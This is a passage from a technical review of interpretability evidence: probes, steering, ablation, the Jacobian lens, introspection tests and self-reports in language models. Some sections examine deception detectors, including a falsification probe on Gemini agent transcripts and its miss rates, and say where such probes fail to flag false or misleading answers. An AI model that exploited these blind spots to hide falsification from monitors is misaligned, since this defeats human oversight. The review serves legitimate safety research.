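For Qwen3-4B, reporting the score as a sentence instead of a number lowered the direction's AUROC only from 0.670 to 0.648, so the direction kept 87% of its excess over chance (0.5). This suggests that it didn't depend on one way of writing the result. But the AUROC of a direction fitted on announced outcomes fell from 0.830 to 0.580 on unannounced ones, so that direction kept 24% of its excess.

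The second comparison overstates the failure to transfer, because unannounced outcomes were harder to read. Even a direction fitted on them reached only 0.670, which is 0.170 above chance. The transferred direction was 0.080 above chance, or 47% of that margin.

A different test gives clearer evidence that history matters. Li and colleagues replayed the announced runs, which in this test contained no score report, and changed only the announcement, so that it gave the opposite outcome. This reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes one turn after the wind. Replacing the sentence about where the agent had landed changed that difference by only 18%. The direction evidently reflects what the model was told beforehand as well as what happened, so two runs with the same result can get different readings. A probe for conflict could have the same weakness if all its training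 examples introduced the conflict in the same way.

### When the probe finds nothing

These failures matter most for probes that researchers hope to use as deception detectors. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case, in which some internal feature is always active when the model deceives. A feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever produced them, would also help, because a detector could then look for statements that the model makes but internally represents as false.

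That second method works only if the model represents a truth that conflicts with its output. When a model is mistaken, there may be no such conflict, and the probe can fail to flag a false answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* distinguishes whether a model refuses a question or invents an answer from whether the answer is correct. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses or invents, so its vectors must reflect that in some form, but correctness depends on the world and the model may not represent it at all.

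A clean result doesn't establish honesty either. A reply can mislead by leaving something out, even if it contains no statement that the model represents as false. The model may also represent the relevant truth in a non-linear form or at a token the probe doesn't read. The conversation may also have changed what the probe's direction tracks.

A probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss many cases of the kind of deception it was trained to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a falsification probe tested on transcripts of Gemini agents. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 18.9%.

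The vectors in this test came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the Gemini transcripts as text. The probe therefore had no access to anything Gemini represented internally but left out of the transcripts. Its success shows that another model's vectors can help detect falsification from transcripts, but does not show whether Gemini internally registered its own statements as false.

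A clean result from the probe may establish little. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs contain falsification and that the 2% false-alarm rate applies to whole runs. The probe would flag about 6 of the 10 and about 20 of the 990 honest runs. Of the roughly 974 runs it didn't flag, about 4 would contain falsification. A clean result would therefore lower the probability of falsification from 1% to about 0.4%, and only for the kind of deception the probe had learned to detect.

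## How can researchers tell whether an internal state drives the answer?

To find out whether a model uses the information in its vectors, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes too. A probe shows only that the vectors contain the information, even if it passes every control.

### Three kinds of edit

Suppose a probe on Qwen finds a direction v, of length one, that separates clashing documents from matching ones. To test whether this direction affects the reply about Irish independence, researchers can use steering, activation patching or a third edit, ablation, which removes whatever amount of the direction a vector h already contains:

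ablation: h becomes h − (h · v)v

For the vector h = (4, 1) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) used earlier, the score h · v is 3.2. Ablation subtracts 3.2 times v from h and leaves (2.08, −1.56), whose score is zero. Patching could instead replace h with a vector from a run where both documents give 1922.

When researchers edit an internal state, the prompt, the weights and everything the model computed before the edit stay the same, and the later layers run as usual. With greedy decoding, any change in the answer must come from the edit. But the edit may include more than the researchers intended. A vector patched in from another run carries over everything that differs between the two runs, so the runs should differ in only one respect.

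### Controls for disturbance and damage

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can change its answer. Researchers therefore repeat the steering with random directions of the same length, and if those have no effect, general disturbance is unlikely to explain the original result. This is a weak test, as it was in the work on judgement and verdict, and steering with directions for other concepts is a stricter one. When researchers compare two parts of a vector, the larger part may have more effect only because it is larger. Scaling both to the same length removes that advantage.

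A patch that breaks the computation can also look like a success. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses a test that distinguishes a broken computation from a real success. Qwen3.6-27B reads a passage and has to look up its language in a table of symbols. Suppose the passage is in Spanish, and the table gives 7 for Spanish and 3 for French. Mazaheri replaces one vector with the corresponding vector from a run with a French passage and a different table. If the model now answers 3, it has taken the language from the other run and looked it up in its own table. It can't have copied the 3 from the other run, because that run's prompt doesn't contain the symbol.

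The score is

effect = P(symbol for the other run's language) − average P(each remaining wrong symbol)

The model chooses among four symbols. If the patch leaves it guessing at random, each symbol has a probability of 25%, and the stricter score counts this as zero effect. Comparing the patched run with the unpatched one would make the same guessing look like an effect of 25 percentage points, because an unpatched model that is nearly always right almost never answers 3. Mazaheri reports six false positives from an earlier run that used this comparison. With the stricter score, patching had no detectable effect up to layer 33 of 64 and an effect of about 11 points at layer 36.

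### Influence under steering and influence in ordinary runs

Even with good controls, a successful intervention shows that a state can influence the answer, not that it normally does. Suppose the score along v lies between −1 and 1 in ordinary runs, and steering raises it to 10. The later layers may respond to a score of 10 even if they ignore variation within the normal range.

Ablation comes closer to testing whether the model ordinarily uses the state, because it shows whether the answer changes without it. But removing the direction sets the score to zero, which can also be unusual. If the score normally lies between 4 and 6, the later layers receive an input they never otherwise get. Replacing the score with one from another ordinary run avoids this problem.

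A null result is also ambiguous, because the researchers may have edited the wrong layer, position or direction, or the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Many researchers steer at the layer where a probe works best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is a good choice, though it studies emotion rather than conflict, in three models that process text, sound and images.

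In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the emotion probe worked best at layer 27. The researchers steered the model towards joy while it replied to 30 neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each reply expressed joy.

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy (95% interval) | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 27, the best for the probe | +0.021 (−0.078 to 0.128) | +0.019 |
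| 18 | +0.152 (−0.004 to 0.313) | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 (0.393 to 0.693) | −0.098 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, the ratio of 0.549 to 0.021. That overstates the difference between layers, because they steered at four layers in the stronger condition and only one in the weaker. Layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27, and its interval just includes zero. Any ratio is also unstable when the smaller effect is this close to zero.

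Layer 27 gave a null result because it is the last of the model's 28 layers (counting from 0), so no later layer can combine the added emotion with the rest of the text before the final conversion into word scores. Across the three models, the best layer for a probe ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through, while the best layer for steering ranged from 48% to 74%. In one model, steering worked best at a later layer than the probe did, so researchers can't reliably find the best steering layer by choosing the probe's best layer or an earlier one.

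Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, searched more layers before accepting a null result. They gave models arithmetic problems with a proposed answer. For 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, the wrong proposal 137 has the right last digit and 138 doesn't, so a model can reject 138 without redoing the whole calculation. A direction separated these two kinds of proposal in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with scores on held-out problems of 0.840 for Llama and 0.752 for Gemma, compared with about 0.47 for shuffled labels.

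Across the range of steering strengths, Gemma's acceptance of proposals rose from 37% to 53% on 200 problems, while steering along a random direction changed it by 1.5 points. Llama hardly responded at any layer the researchers tried. Its answer margin moved by at most 0.186, while Gemma's moved by up to 4.102.

Steering at the wrong layer is therefore unlikely to explain Llama's result. Steering along the wrong direction still might, since Llama could check the last digit in a way that this direction misses. But Llama's behaviour also suggests that it may have made little use of the last digit, leaving little for steering to reveal. Among proposals to which the model gave about equal probability beforehand, Gemma was more likely to accept those with the right last digit, while Llama showed almost no such preference.

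### The J-space

Probes need labelled examples of whatever researchers hope to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a method of looking for anything a model is ready to put into words. The researchers tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model. There is little other internal evidence from models of this kind.

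Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects the logit lens for differences between the earlier layers and the final one. A Jacobian is a table of small effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector when one number of the earlier vector changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, and included effects on later positions as well as the current one:

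J = average of (∂ final vector / ∂ vector at this layer)

They then applied the table to a vector h from that layer:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that h tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix this general tendency with how the model uses h in that prompt.

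The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space is the set of vectors that researchers can build by adding a few of these directions together, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Any vector can be split into a J-space part, which is the closest such combination, and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the vectors. The J-space also misses concepts that need several tokens to name.

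For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vectors, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The model could also represent the spider outside the J-space, and that part might matter just as much. To compare the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each unspoken concept by averaging over prompts that implied it, without using the J-lens. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space parts of two concepts produced the new concept's answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainders did so 28% of the time, even though they carried about 85% to 90% of the variation.

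They also swapped the remainders while holding the concept's J-space values at their original levels. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space in later layers. This kind of control shows the route an effect takes, which a simple steering test can't do.

The method selects directions by their effect on output words, so it builds in some connection between the J-space and a model's reports. The J-space's role in unstated steps such as "spider" is more informative, because the word never has to appear in the output.

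### One readable word, different uses

A state can affect one answer but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens directions for Spanish and French. When asked for the language, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence the researchers inserted.

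Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally visible in the J-lens in all of these tasks, so its visibility didn't indicate whether the answer depended on it. Claude must have had some other representation of Spanish that let it write in the language, and the exchange didn't change that representation.

Removing the strongest J-lens directions also affected some tasks much more than others. Claude's scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed, while its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the removal. Anthropic, which develops Claude, therefore describes the J-space as uninvolved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. An error or a conflict could in principle affect an answer either through the J-space or outside it, so checking the J-space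 alone would not be enough.

### Detecting a topic or a claim

A J-lens readout contains words rather than statements, so "Taiwan" could appear whether the model represents Taiwan as a country or as a province of China. This problem arose in a small pilot experiment to detect when a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gives answers that follow political guidelines and contradict what it otherwise represents.

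The experimenters measured conflict as how strongly a relevant word appeared in the J-space when the reply did not make the corresponding statement. They wrote 95 sensitive questions and paired each with a harmless one of the same form. For example, they paired a question about whether Taiwan is a sovereign, independent country with the same question about Iceland. The measure separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.97 for proper nouns, but 0.55 when the experimenters pooled all types of word.

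The question about Iceland is a poor control because it doesn't mention Taiwan or anything else about China. Questions about China that had nothing to do with the guidelines produced 89% of the signal. The measure seems to have detected the topic, and there is little evidence that it could identify the particular claim the model was avoiding.

The experimenters then trained the model on 17,439 answers that followed the guidelines. They expected the conflict measure to fall if the model came to hold the views in those answers, but it rose to 130% of its original level for relevant words and 115% for irrelevant ones. The training may have taught the model only to produce the approved statements. It also changed the vectors that the J-lens reads, which would explain why the measure rose even for irrelevant words. The rise therefore doesn't show that the model still privately disagreed with its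 answers. The pilot used one model and ran each condition once, so its failure to find a claim-specific signal is not strong evidence that none exists.

The same limitation would apply to the Irish example. A readout containing both "1922" and "1985" would show that both dates were available, but not that the model had marked them as incompatible.

### Similar readouts, different effects

Mazaheri tested what makes a word visible in the J-lens. Some prompts required Qwen3.6-27B to identify the language of a passage and look it up in a symbol table. Others had the same passage and table but asked a question that didn't depend on the language. The language's name ranked higher in the J-lens when the question depended on it. A simple difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because the model was right 94% of the time in both cases.

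An ordinary probe could identify the language whether or not the question depended on it. When the question didn't, the probe was still right 57.5% of the time, compared with 9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe therefore showed that the information was present, but the J-lens was more useful for telling whether the task required it.

A model component's effect on the J-lens readout was a poor predictor of its effect on the answer. Mazaheri found three components that shifted the readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

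The way researchers score the readout can also hide a difference between layers. One of Mazaheri's measures was the word's percentile among all 248,320 tokens in the vocabulary. Moving from 25th place to first raises this score by only 0.0001, but it raises a logarithmic score by 1.4 points. On the logarithmic scale, patching at layer 39 had at least 17 times the effect of patching at any of the earlier layers below the middle of the network. On the percentile scale, it had only 1.1 to 2.7 times the effect, a difference that chance could explain.

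### Exchanging the reportable part

Kawada and Kellis used the J-lens to test whether the part of a model's state that it can put into words determines which evidence it accepts. Their behavioural results suggest that models often use answers they would reject if asked to check them. They gave twelve models logic puzzles that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying a list of conditions, along with a proposed solution that broke at least one condition. The models adopted these solutions 93% to 100% of the time. When asked to check the same solutions separately and allowed to write out their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90%. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the solutions when solving the puzzles and rejected all of them when checking.

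The checking figures are weak evidence of ability because this test included only invalid solutions, so a model that always said "invalid" would have scored 100%. In a fairer test on single conditions, the same eleven models had balanced accuracies of 0.67 to 1.00, so most of them had some ability to check. This doesn't show whether they used that ability while solving the puzzle, because the checking happened in another conversation and with more written reasoning. On physics and biology problems, Gemma-4-31B adopted wrong proposals 93% of the time when it answered briefly. When it could write out its working, the rate was 21% in the third of replies with the most working.

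To examine the internal state, Kawada and Kellis went back to arithmetic with a proposed answer. They took the vectors from a run in which the model accepted the proposal (h₁) and from one in which it didn't (h₂). Writing P(h) for the J-space part of a vector, they replaced h₁ with one of two mixtures:

J-space exchange: h₁ − P(h₁) + P(h₂)

remainder exchange: h₂ − P(h₂) + P(h₁)

If the accepting run had a J-space part of 5 and a remainder of 2, and the other run had a J-space part of 1 and a remainder of 9, the first mixture would have a J-space part of 1 and a remainder of 2. The second would have a J-space part of 5 and a remainder of 9. The table shows how many of 60 proposals each model accepted.

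| Part exchanged | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 25 |
| Whole vector | 0 | 13 |
| J-space part | 28 | 25 |
| Remainder | 0 | 15 |
| Random subspace of matching dimension | 28 | 25 |

Exchanging the J-space part changed nothing in either model. Exchanging the remainder had the full effect of a whole-vector exchange in Llama, and in Qwen it prevented 10 of the 12 acceptances that the whole-vector exchange prevented. The remainder is by far the larger part, but size alone doesn't explain this, because a random change of the same size had much less effect on Llama.

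Kawada and Kellis conclude that the state that determines acceptance lies outside the part the model can put into words. That conclusion follows only if the J-space exchange changed what the model reported, and it didn't. Before answering, Llama called the proposed value correct on 58 of 60 problems, whichever part the researchers exchanged. After answering, it called the value correct on 29 problems, both with no exchange and with the J-space exchange. Since the J-space exchange changed neither the answer nor the report, it may have been too weak to test anything.

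These verdicts also make it hard to say that Llama recognised an error and ignored it. Beforehand, it labelled nearly all of the wrong proposed values correct. Its later verdicts matched its answers. When the whole-vector or remainder exchange stopped it from accepting any proposal, it labelled all 60 incorrect.

Arithmetic may also be a poor test for the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping number words often failed to change Claude's answers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture. The remainder may therefore have carried the proposed number. In that case, swapping the remainder would remove the proposed number without affecting any decision about whether to trust it.

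Kawada and Kellis also found that the result depends on how they divide the vector. When they divided it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns recurring patterns in a model's vectors, the 25 strongest patterns in each layer carried 75% of the whole-vector effect in Llama. The state that affects acceptance can therefore lie largely outside the J-space and still be interpretable by another method.

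### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The evidence that a model uses an internal signal is better when that signal is its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option and rescaled it to improve calibration. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

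GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers modelled its choices as

P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)

where σ converts any number into a probability. At average difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question or the content of its wording, and it did so even though the researchers had measured it before abstaining was an option. The fit was still modest, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 for confidence alone (0 means no better than predicting the average rate every time, and 1 is a perfect fit).

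In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold. The model abstained more often when the threshold was higher, and its confidence measured earlier still predicted which questions it would skip. The threshold and the measured confidence had effects of about equal size.

The steering test used Gemma 3 27B. The steering direction was the model's average vector on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, minus its average vector on 25 where that preference was weak. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 7.0% when steered towards confidence, and 66.5% when steered the other way. The baseline was unsteered runs rather than steering in random directions, but general disturbance would not be expected to move the rate so far both up and down.

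The direction may represent something narrower than confidence, however. Kumaran and colleagues selected the 50 questions by

margin = highest probability of an answer − probability of abstaining

This preference determines whether the model abstains. A vector built from it could directly change whether the model answers or abstains, without changing the model's confidence in the answer.

A follow-up analysis attributed 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. This doesn't resolve the problem, because Gemma chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. Finding that the probabilities shifted is therefore close to restating that the choices changed.

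Other measurements show that a signal can affect behaviour without being very accurate. A probe on Gemma's vectors just before its first-round answer explained 58% of the variation in the model's rescaled confidence and 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated when asked separately. But the same vectors predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for rescaled confidence.

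When the researchers steered Gemma towards low confidence, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When they steered it towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. By subtraction, Gemma was right on about 51% of the additional questions, so the questions it had skipped were only slightly harder than the ones it had answered.

Researchers could separate confidence from the preference for abstaining by building a steering direction from Gemma's confident and unconfident answers in the first round, when it had no option to abstain, and applying that direction in the second. If the direction also changed how often Gemma abstained, the change could not be due to a preference for abstaining built into the direction.

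## What can answers, self-reports and reasoning text reveal on their own?

Without access to a model's weights, outside evaluators have to rely on the text it produces and, where a service provides them, the probabilities of its output tokens. Each kind of evidence supports some conclusions and not others:

| Evidence | An inference it supports | An inference it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The model gives this answer to this prompt | The model lacks the information for a better answer |
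| Answers to varied prompts | A particular change in the prompt changes the answer | The model's judgement changed along with its answer |
| Self-report | The model describes itself this way when asked in this way | The description comes from inspecting an internal state |
| Reasoning text | The model put a step or a conflict into words | The answer followed from those words |
| Token probabilities | The output scores favour one answer over another by a certain amount | The vectors contain nothing beyond what those scores reflect |

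A wrong answer may depend on the format of the request. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave GPT-4o logic problems with made-up operators. One operator, TARN, gives True only when both inputs are False. When the prompt told the model to answer with only "True" or "False", it solved 33% of 30 two-step TARN problems, worse than random guessing. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it solved all 30.

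GPT-4o could evidently solve these problems, though the short answers alone would not have shown it. But the two sets of answers together can't show whether it worked out the right value in the short version and failed to give it, or computed that value only as it wrote out the steps. Token probabilities would narrow this down, since they can reveal a good ranking even when the threshold is misplaced, but they can't recover information that never reached the output scores.

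### Detecting an inserted concept

Self-reports are hard to check because there is usually no independent record of the state they describe. Researchers can get around this by creating the state themselves. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated an experiment that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran on Claude in 2025. They used Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, which are far larger than most models in probe studies.

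For each of 821 nouns, such as "bread", they subtracted the model's vector for neutral prompts from its vector for prompts about the noun. They steered the model by adding the difference to the residual stream at one layer. In the prompt, they told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

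| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct name at the best layer for naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The rates leave out incoherent replies. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, so false alarms could explain the lowest detection rates, such as 3.6% at one of Qwen's later layers. The rates at the best layers are much too high for false alarms to explain.

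Steering might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this on plain questions whose answer was obviously no, but more on questions that resembled the experiment. At many layers, the steered Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed to have received one itself. Even in one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported its own injections more often than either of these, so part of the effect remains after these controls, but counting yes answers alone exaggerates it.

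Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this account, a model names "bread" correctly only because steering towards bread makes it more likely to write the word. The timing of the guesses fits this explanation. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the concept was injected at the earliest of four layers and about 43 words when it was injected at the latest. In another test, replacing the model's initial "Ok" with the concept word raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4.

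The "apple" guesses are weaker evidence because they come only from trials in which the model failed to name the concept, so they can't show how it found the right name in the others. The result of another test is also less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. When the researchers stopped steering before Qwen began its reply, detection changed little, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. At the earlier layers, where detection was strongest and easiest to distinguish from a bias towards yes, stopping made no significant difference to these mentions. Continued steering therefore can't explain the correct names at those layers. Some trace of the concept apparently remained from the prompt, and it could have made the word more likely without any introspection.

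A "no" is also hard to interpret, because an evaluator who sees only the answer would miss any shift towards "yes" in the model's middle layers. Lederman and Mahowald applied the unembedding matrix to those layers in trials where the model denied any injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, and then fell in the late layers. Injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is no, so a general push towards "yes" probably doesn't explain the increase.

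### Can the prompt explain the report?

A model that correctly reports an injection might only be detecting that something about the situation is odd, rather than inspecting its own state. To test this, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition that changed the prompt instead of the vectors, with instructions such as "You are obsessed with X."

When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B also classified manipulative prompts as injections. This is not much of a mistake, since neither option describes a manipulative prompt. A version with a third option, for changed text, is more informative. In that version, Llama performed at about chance and chose the injection disproportionately often. Gemma-3-27B, which had detected injections with two options, mostly reported no intervention with three. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported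 an intervention in either version.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the models may be detecting anomalies in general. The test with "Bread" in place of "Ok" is evidence against the broadest version of this idea, because the out-of-place word never led Qwen3-235B or Llama 405B to report an injection when there was no steering. But a stray word is a much milder anomaly than an instruction to be obsessed with bread, and the two studies used different models. Gemma's change of behaviour also suggests that part of the failure came from the format of the question.

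Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test that asks models to predict labels computed from their own vectors. Researchers run a model on sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her. They score each sentence's vector along a chosen direction and divide the scores into two groups, which become the labels. The model then sees labeled sentences and has to predict the label of a new one. If the direction separates kind acts from cruel ones, anyone could learn the rule by reading the examples, so success would not show that the model knows its own vectors.

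One control used a classifier that saw only the average of the sentence's token vectors before the first layer, where they reflect only which tokens are present. It typically matched or beat the models' own predictions for labels based on the main patterns of variation in the vectors. In another control, the researchers shuffled the "moral" and "immoral" labels before fitting the direction trained on moral judgements. The new direction still measured something in the vectors, but it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

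These controls establish that the original scores did not require access to internal states. They are weaker evidence that the models lack such access, because a model could have it and still fail to learn an arbitrary rule from examples. The standard itself also needs care. Singh and colleagues ask for labels that can't be recovered from the input, but for a fixed model the text x determines the vector h(x), and the vector determines the label:

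y = g(h(x))

Anyone with the weights could therefore compute every label from the text. The requirement makes sense only relative to a particular observer, such as a simple classifier or a person reading the conversation.

Another of these tests concerns conflicts like the one about Irish independence. A model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris receives a text that says Rome. Researchers measure how strongly each answer dominates across the layers, sort the results into three levels, and ask the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues compared published results for two models with a classifier that saw only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome":

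| Accuracy | Llama 3 70B, Paris | Llama 3 70B, Rome | Gemma 3 27B, Paris | Gemma 3 27B, Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common level | 42% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
| The model's prediction | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier with two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The classifier had 450 training examples, while the model had 30 in its prompt, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But for the answer in the text, both models also did worse than a rule that always picks the most common level, although the balanced examples in their prompts didn't show which level that was. These results are poor evidence that a model can monitor a conflict between what it has learned and what it reads.

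### Feedback on an unchanging sentence

If the text never changes, a model can't succeed by writing something different. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, used this idea to test whether models can control their vectors. They told a model to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without explaining how they calculated it. A probe on the model's vectors estimated the probability p that the sentence was positive, and the model received one of two scores:

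s₁ = 100p, rounded down

s₀ = 100 − s₁

If p is 0.62, the model receives a score of 62 under the first rule and 38 under the second. A model that can control this aspect of its vectors should raise p under the first rule and lower it under the second. Other sessions used random scores, and other probes estimated whether a sentence was true or morally acceptable.

For sentiment at the middle layer, p rose over the session under all three kinds of feedback. In total, 45 of the 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction. These comparisons covered four models, three topics, five layers and two measures (the probe and the model's own description of the sentence). Aoki and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so chance is unlikely to explain most of these results. But all the effects were small (less than half a standard deviation on the probe measure), and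 more than half of the significant differences came from sentiment.

The score could also affect the model as ordinary text. A model that sees "Score: 90" after a sentence may treat the number as praise and represent the sentence more positively. Under the first rule, sentences that already have a high p receive high scores, so their p would drift upwards. It would drift less under the second rule. Random scores don't rule this out. A better control would replay the scores from one session in a session with a different sentence. If p rose just as much, the numbers alone could explain the change.

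Aoki and colleagues caution that failure at this task doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, although reliable success would have been evidence of control.

### Reported risk and risky choices

A self-report could still be useful without any introspection if it predicted what a model does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by adding the same steering direction at the same strength while a model answered questionnaires and while it made risky choices. They ran the two tasks in separate sessions so that the questionnaire answers couldn't influence the choices.

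The four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. In one task, a model decides how many cards to turn over, each of which can add to its winnings or end in a loss. In the other, it decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. One questionnaire covers general personality, and the other contains direct questions about willingness to take risks.

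The researchers built the directions in nine ways, which fall into the four groups below. For each direction, they measured

effect = (result with +α − result with −α) / (standard deviation of this difference for random directions)

where α is the steering strength, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 away from the average for random directions, in the intended direction.

| Source of the direction | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-report |
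|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from descriptions and personality profiles changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed choices in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. So a model that describes itself as more adventurous after such an intervention does not necessarily take more risks.

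Only the directions built from task instructions affected both. To test whether shared wording was responsible, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 "shortcut" directions for features such as task wording, large quantities, the response format and agreement with questionnaire items, and subtracted them from the steering directions. The instruction directions kept 32% of their effect on choices, compared with 74% for the directions built from the model's own choices. Most of the loss came from removing quantities, which appear in instructions like "Flip as many cards as possible."

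The paper concludes that these directions affect choices largely through wording. But in both tasks, taking more risk means choosing a larger number, so removing quantity from the direction may remove part of the risky behaviour as well as the shortcut. The directions built from the models' choices don't seem to represent a general willingness to take risks, since they kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other task.

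The researchers then combined a direction that moved choices (B) with one that moved self-reports (S):

v = normalise[(1 − β)B + sβS]

Here β sets the weight of the self-report direction, s is +1 or −1, and "normalise" scales the result to length one. With B = (1, 0), S = (0, 1), β = 0.5 and s = −1, v is about (0.71, −0.71), which pushes towards riskier choices and more cautious self-reports. Combinations meant to move choices and self-reports the same way did so in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report part, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases. These percentages don't measure how large the changes were.

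This is good evidence that self-reports and choices can vary separately, though it doesn't show how often they do so in an unsteered model. It also weakens the case for using one as a check on the other. The 91% result shows that two almost unrelated directions can produce matching reports and choices, so a match is weak evidence that both come from a single disposition.

### From a story about conflict to internal conflict

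*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) examines self-reports that describe conflict. The researchers treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and asked about their past, relationships and work. The models described pretraining as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment and safety testing as betrayal. ChatGPT described a tension between helping people and having to refuse them. Claude declined to play the client.

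The paper describes a recurring pattern in the models' output and makes no claim about suffering or any particular internal representation. This is narrower than the claim in its subtitle that this method reveals "internal conflict".

The version dated 21 July 2026 tests the pattern in 525 sessions with five variants of the three products. The researchers coded the answers for eleven themes, including punishment, constraint and fear of replacement, without seeing which condition each answer came from. They then compared the overall amount of these themes between conditions, in standard deviations:

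| Change to the conversation | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Keeping the history, compared with a new chat for every question | 0.13 (−0.15 to 0.41) |
| Telling the model that its emotional account was wrong | 0.29 (−0.27 to 0.85) |
| Telling it to disregard what it had said about itself | −0.39 (−0.95 to 0.17) |
| Requiring unemotional answers in the third person | −0.07 (−0.63 to 0.48) |
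| Replacing therapy with a performance review | 0.41 (−0.15 to 0.97) |
| Banning words about training | −1.05 (−1.65 to −0.46) |

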